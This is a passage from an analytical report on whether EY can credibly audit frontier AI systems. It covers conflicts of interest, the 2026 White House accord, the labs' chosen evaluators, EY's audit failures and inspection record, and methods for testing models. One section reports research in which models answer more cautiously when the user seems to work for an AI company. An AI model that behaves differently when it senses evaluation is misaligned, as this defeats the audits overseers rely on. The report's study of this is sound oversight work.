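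The rules leave a larger gap when the client did not make the AI. Suppose the bank's loan model runs on Microsoft's cloud and EY gives the bank an opinion on the model. EY has no alliance with the bank, so the ban on close relationships does not apply, even though finding Microsoft's technology at fault would embarrass EY's ally. The code's general duty to identify and deal with threats to objectivity still applies, but EY is the first to judge how serious the threat is. Few companies build their own large models, so this situation is likely to be common.

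Investments can create similar ties. Amazon and Google, two of EY's largest audit clients, have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A damning EY report on Anthropic could reduce the value of those stakes, which are included in accounts that EY audits. If either investor had significant influence over Anthropic and the stake was material to the investor's accounts, the SEC would treat Anthropic as an affiliate of an audit client, and the stricter rules would apply.

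### The White House accord

These questions became more urgent on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. EY therefore audits at least two of the companies that promised to bring in an outsider. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, each company agreed to have four layers of control:

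1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

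Any financial auditor would recognise this arrangement, which strengthens EY's case for doing the work. But the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. The order is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to test,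 and the auditor could end up helping to write them.

On 1 October, two days after the signing, EY published *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), which told companies that "trust must now be proven" and recommended governance, controls, independent assurance and board oversight. In November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) urged boards to oversee AI more actively. Richard Jackson, who leads on AI in EY's assurance practice, and Megan Duggan, a partner in risk consulting, co-wrote both articles. The advice is sensible, and it also advertises both practices. A board that hired Duggan's colleagues to design its controls would need to look outside EY for an independent opinion on those controls.

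Two competitors want the accord to say who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define an assessor's qualifications or independence, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An audit firm might test controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistook a limited finding for a general endorsement. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements could help her business, but she is right about what the accord leaves out.

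The other competitor is A-LIGN, a compliance auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. EY could make the same argument, because a firm that spends money on independence checks is at a disadvantage if a buyer can meet its commitment by hiring an auditor that skips those checks.

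### Whom the laboratories chose

On 18 September, before the accord, Anthropic announced that its first evaluator would be Accenture, a consulting and technology company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, test the models and their safeguards, and try to find blind spots.

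Accenture has much the same conflict as EY. It helps companies deploy AI, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, but it is not an audit firm and the SEC's rules for auditors do not bind it.

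A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its risk assessments. It also listed SecureBio as another evaluator. Under Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator can't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it could pass the dependence test. But the test may be too weak, because a consultant can want a product to succeed without depending on its maker.

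OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names the research organisations it chose as evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord, and finds the claim plausible. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named EY or any other Big Four firm among its evaluators.

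Specialist firms have conflicts of interest too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He adds that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The company under assessment can also influence the result through the terms of access. If those terms are restrictive, even a firm with no commercial ties to the company could produce a misleading report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles OpenAI had already published for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees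 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### EY's answer and the proposed remedies

EY answers the independence objection by pointing to professional accountability. Accountancy Age's *EY and ACCA urge stronger AI checks to bridge trust gaps* (2025) reports that EY and ACCA asked policymakers to strengthen it. An accountant who hides a conflict risks professional discipline, whereas a researcher at a testing firm may risk only their reputation. In a foreword to the joint paper with EY, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, goes further and calls the delivery of trust the profession's "foundation".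 That is an aspiration, and the PeopleSoft case shows that EY has not always lived up to it. The enforceable rules are a better argument, because they would have stopped an audit firm from entering a partnership like Accenture's with an audit client.

EY's size also does not guarantee its independence, because the partner in charge of a large client can depend on that client even when the firm does not. A contract worth $200 million a year would bring in about 0.35% of EY's $57 billion revenue, so EY could argue that no single laboratory could threaten the firm. But Enron's $52 million in fees was also less than 1% of Andersen's revenue.

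Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Desai wants assessors to reveal relevant commercial relationships before work starts and to document how they manage the conflicts. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. For the bank's report, EY would have to state that it sells services built on Microsoft's technology. Readers could then give the opinion less weight, but they would have to guess how much less.

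Separating audit from consulting would remove more of the conflict, and EY came close to doing it. In September 2022 its leaders backed Project Everest, a plan to turn most of the consulting business and much of the tax practice into a separate listed company. The plan appealed partly because it would let the consultants form alliances with technology companies that EY audits. EY abandoned it in April 2023 after its US leaders refused to go ahead, in a dispute mainly over how to divide the tax practice. A split would also have weakened EY's AI assurance, because many of the people who know how to build AI systems would have left with the consulting business. British regulators have adopted a milder version, under which the Big Four run their UK audit practices separately from the rest of each firm and pay audit partners from audit profits.

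Neither remedy changes who pays. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better than its own arrangement with Accenture, but that neither source exists yet. A pooled fund could collect a levy from every laboratory, and an independent body could choose the assessor and set the scope. That body would need to control the appointment as well as the money, because a laboratory that picked its own assessor could still reward a lenient one. EY's alliances would remain a problem, so the body would also need to know about them before making an appointment. The six companies are choosing their own auditors for the December deadline.

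## Does EY have the competence and the record?

Independence helps only if the assessor can find what is wrong and is willing to report it. Public findings by regulators and courts show that EY's record in auditing accounts is mixed. That record is only a partial guide to how well it would audit AI, because testing a model takes skills that most financial auditors have never needed. The cases below also involve different member firms, in Germany, the United States, Britain and Canada, though all of them sell under the EY name.

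### Wirecard, the ethics exams and NMC Health

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably did not exist. A trustee in Asia had supposedly held the money in bank accounts on Wirecard's behalf. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not directly ask a Singapore bank where the money was supposedly held to confirm the balances, and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. When EY pressed for confirmation of the 2019 figures, banks in the Philippines said the documents were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

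In 2023 APAS, Germany's audit regulator, ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five auditors individually.

An AI assessor needs the same habit of getting evidence from outside the client. The loan-screening bank could hand over false test results for its model, with the supplier's certificate attached. The assessor will miss this unless it draws its own sample of decisions from the live system. Wirecard counts heavily against EY here because even trainee auditors learn to ask a bank to confirm a balance.

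In 2022 EY US admitted that its auditors had cheated on the ethics exams they need for their licences, and that it had withheld evidence of the cheating from the SEC's investigators. It agreed to pay $100 million, the largest penalty the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022).

The timing made the second offence worse. On 19 June 2019 an EY employee reported that someone in the audit group had emailed them the answers to an ethics exam. The next day EY told the SEC, in effect, that it had no current problem with cheating. CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC* (2022) quotes the SEC's finding that EY lawyers who approved the response knew about the tip. EY then investigated and confirmed the cheating but did not correct its answer, even after its senior lawyers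 had discussed the matter with senior management. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case* (2022) explains that the SEC, unusually, required two independent consultants, one of them to examine how EY had handled the inquiry.

The cheating matters for AI because training records are much of the proof a large firm can offer that thousands of its staff are competent. The silence matters more, because an assessor that learns of a dangerous fault after signing its report has to correct the report, even if the client and the assessor's own lawyers would rather it didn't. EY failed to do the equivalent with its own regulator.

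EY has also had trouble getting staff to disclose their investments. *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (Ho, 2025) reports that EY checked a sample of its managers in the year to March 2020 and found that 26% had not reported financial relationships, although they certified their compliance every quarter. That was down from 46% in 2018 and 32% in 2019. Deloitte had drawn similar criticism four times in a row.

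The third case, over NMC Health, ended without a ruling. NMC, a hospital operator founded in the United Arab Emirates, was one of the 100 largest companies on the London stock market before it disclosed more than $4 billion of hidden debt and collapsed in 2020. Its administrators sued EY over the audits for 2012 to 2018. Their barrister told the High Court that EY had made "no real attempt" to see NMC's complete general ledger, the master record of its transactions, according to The Lawyer's *In court this week* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health* (2025) reports a further allegation that EY kept auditing despite suspecting that managers were withholding documents. EY denied negligence and argued that senior people at NMC had hidden the fraud from its auditors, The National (2025) reported.

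The trial ran for 15 weeks, according to City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict*. The administrators withdrew the claim before the judge ruled, and The National (2026) reports that a court order of 29 January awarded no damages or costs. The two sides had settled without EY admitting liability. In May, Bloomberg Government's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026) reported that the administrators' latest filing showed £105.5 million from legal settlements, and that people familiar with the matter said EY had paid this sum. That is only about 5% of the £1.94 billion claimed, but far more than EY would have paid to end a hopeless case.

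The allegations concern scepticism, which an AI auditor would need whenever a laboratory said it could not produce the logs of its failed tests. But no judge ruled on the allegations, so NMC is much weaker evidence against EY than Wirecard is.

### What American inspectors found

The best evidence about EY's ordinary work, which famous failures reveal little about, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board after Enron, and it inspects a selection of EY US's audits every year and publishes the results. An audit counts as deficient if EY signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the accounts later turn out to be right.

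Going Concern's *EY's Auditing Has Reverted Back to Being Bad* lists EY's deficiency rates as 31% in the 2017 inspection, 26% in 2018, 18% in 2019 and 15% in 2020. The later figures in this table come from the PCAOB's *2023 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2024) and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026):

| Inspection year | Deficient, of all audits reviewed | Deficient, of audits chosen for risk |
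|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 of 56 (21%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| 2022 | 25 of 54 (46%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 2023 | 22 of 59 (37%) | 19 of 43 (44%) |
| 2024 | 18 of 64 (28%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| 2025 | 3 of 64 (5%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |

Inspectors choose most audits because they expect problems, and they review only parts of each one, so these rates do not describe EY's audits as a whole. The PCAOB also cautions against comparing years. It chose 25 audits at random in 2021 but only 13 in 2022, which explains some of that year's jump. The mix of audits does not explain the latest fall, because in both 2024 and 2025 inspectors picked 48 for risk, 12 at random and 4 for special topics.

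EY made the 5% a centrepiece of *Our commitment to audit quality* (2026), its annual report on the subject. *EY reports improved audit quality* (Cohn, 2026) describes the change as the biggest improvement ever in EY's inspection findings. In *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), EY said the improvement was a "direct result" of spending $1 billion on technology and talent. Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025) gives other reasons: EY had dropped some audit clients, set up central teams for difficult accounting questions and moved more than two-thirds of the work to before the client's year-end. AI probably contributed little, because EY introduced its new AI tools in 2025 and the inspectors mostly reviewed audits of 2024 accounts. EY's Richard Jackson expected the benefits to appear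 in later inspections.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, suspects that the Big Four's inspection results improved more because the inspectors changed than because the auditors did. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he notes that the firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, when the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. The SEC under President Trump had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and the new chair used to work at EY. Kramer puts the odds of EY's improvement being luck at 1 in 6,000, but either better audits or gentler inspectors could explain a result that unlikely, and he concedes that his explanation is speculative. Inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they reviewed at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, which is evidence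 against a general softening. But a regulator that favoured only the largest firms would produce the same pattern.

The details of the three deficient audits are more useful than the deficiency rate for judging EY as an AI assessor. In one, EY relied on an insurer's own schedules without testing their accuracy. In another, it asked a technology company's managers about their plans for foreign earnings and did nothing further to check the answer. In the third, it did not evaluate how a consumer company's staff reviewed the budgets behind its sales incentives. All three resemble the Wirecard failure, though they are less serious, in that EY accepted what the client supplied or said. The main skill EY would bring to AI is testing controls, but insufficient testing of controls was the most common fault in both 2024, when it affected 13 audits, and 2025, when it affected two.

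The PCAOB inspects a sample of EY's audits of listed companies and publishes how many fell short, but no comparable body does this for EY's AI engagements. If EY gave the bank an unsupported opinion on its loan model, the bank's customers might never find out.

### EY Canada's withdrawn study

EY's own use of AI is another indication of its competence. In May 2026 EY Canada withdrew *Points of Attack*, a 44-page study of fraud in customer loyalty schemes, after GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, reported that most of the study's citations were fake. EY had credited the study to two partners and a senior manager.

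GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how the company searches for public reports by large consulting firms and runs their citations through its Hallucination Check software, after which a member of staff verifies the results by hand. In EY's study GPTZero found a reference to a McKinsey report that does not exist. The same false reference had appeared six months earlier on a little-known financial technology blog. The study also valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page and only the unused points at $200 billion on another, although it put the unused share at 30% to 50%.

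GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in EY's cybersecurity report, or 59%, were hallucinated, according to its news release, which is quoted in Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* reports that more than 70% were fabricated, broken or incorrectly referenced, which would be at least 19 of the 27. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* mixes the two counts by applying this wider description to the 16.

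Even the narrow count involves some judgement. GPTZero labelled one article hallucinated because its link was dead, while allowing that the publisher might have removed the page. GPTZero also benefits from the publicity of catching a famous firm, since it sells Hallucination Check and ends its write-up by inviting readers to try it. But anyone can look for the McKinsey report or compare the two $200 billion figures. EY removed the study and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. It also said that it takes accuracy seriously, has an organisation-wide commitment to using AI responsibly and had not produced the study for a client.

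International Accounting Bulletin reports that EY's consultants in Canada had used the study as marketing for cybersecurity services. An assurance report would normally go through stricter review, so the study is weak evidence of how EY's auditors work. It is better evidence of how EY governs its own AI, since two partners put their names to a document that breached EY's principle of reliability. In the magazine of ACCA, EY's partner on the 2025 policy paper, the accountant Ghani argues that a basic analytical review would have caught the $200 billion error.

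The rest of the Big Four have had similar trouble. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 government report that contained invented references (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). KPMG pulled a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about their organizations (The Next Web, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero found that only 5 of that report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to Going Concern. In four reports from PwC Middle East, GPTZero found only four citations that met its strict definition of a fake, but also many claims that the cited sources did not support.

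Using AI in audits could do more damage than a bad brochure. In June 2025, Paoli notes, Britain's Financial Reporting Council warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits. EY's auditors already use AI to match figures in clients' accounts with EY's own documents, and in 2025 the firm planned to give AI agents lower-risk audit work in 2026.

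### Testing a model and testing its controls

Testing a frontier model, one of the most capable available, means finding out what it can do and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* lists what an assessor might need, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the developer's internal evaluations, transcripts of simulated attacks and incident reports. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most. He thinks a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none if nobody is there to explain them.

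The assessor also has to know how models behave when they are being tested. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to detect in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

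This undermines the statistics that auditors are used to. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fails every time. A model that complied 1% of the time would still refuse all 300 requests about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above roughly 1%. Across a million real attempts, that could still mean 10,000 successes. Even this limit holds only if the model behaves the same way with the evaluator as with other users, whereas an auditor sampling invoices can assume that picking an invoice doesn't change it.

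Any change to the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can use may also invalidate an audit finding. In January 2026, AVERI, an institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance that take this into account. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

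An auditor of controls has a different job. Suppose a laboratory will not release a model until it passes a test of whether it gives help with biological weapons. The auditor checks that the laboratory ran the test before every release, on the version it released, and that someone with authority acted on any failure. Judging whether the test would catch a dangerous model takes a biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Without them, the auditor could correctly report that the laboratory ran the test every time, even if the test was useless.

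EY's experience transfers well to checks on timing, versions and approvals, which resemble the work in the ISO/IEC 42001 engagement described earlier. These checks cover part of what the White House accord requires, but a control that depends on a technical test is effective only if the test itself works.

### Who should lead

Chiodo's standard for an audit team favours specialists. He argues that the team should have an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. To audit a frontier laboratory by that standard, EY would need people who have trained large models, and it would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them. The engineers it is recruiting into assurance may help, but the job EY describes is quite different from research on frontier models.

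However, there are few specialist evaluators, and no professional body can bar them from practising. EY has a far larger workforce. Scale matters more for the thousands of banks, hospitals and employers that use AI, where much of the work is checking data, approvals and monitoring, than for the six companies in the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have already found evaluators among small research groups.

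The argument from discipline is stronger than EY's record suggests. Inspectors faulted 46% of the EY audits they reviewed in 2022, and outsiders know this because a regulator published the figure. No one publishes an equivalent figure for METR or Apollo Research, whose reputations rest largely on their own reports. But the argument won't fully apply to EY's AI work until someone inspects that work too.

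Some organisations are trying to combine the two professions. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which represents US accountants, has a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that publishes a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The offering pairs accountants' assurance with quarterly technical retesting. This is a clear improvement on an annual report, but a supplier that updates its agent every few weeks could change it several times between tests. Retesting after every significant change, and at least quarterly, would largely solve that problem.

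EY could do something similar by hiring a specialist to test the model and signing the opinion itself. ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to use an expert's work, but the practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion and has to understand the work well enough to judge it. If EY's team could not tell a weak test from a strong one, it would be trusting a third party's paperwork, as it did at Wirecard. EY does not appear to have published a test of a frontier model, so a buyer has no public example of its work.
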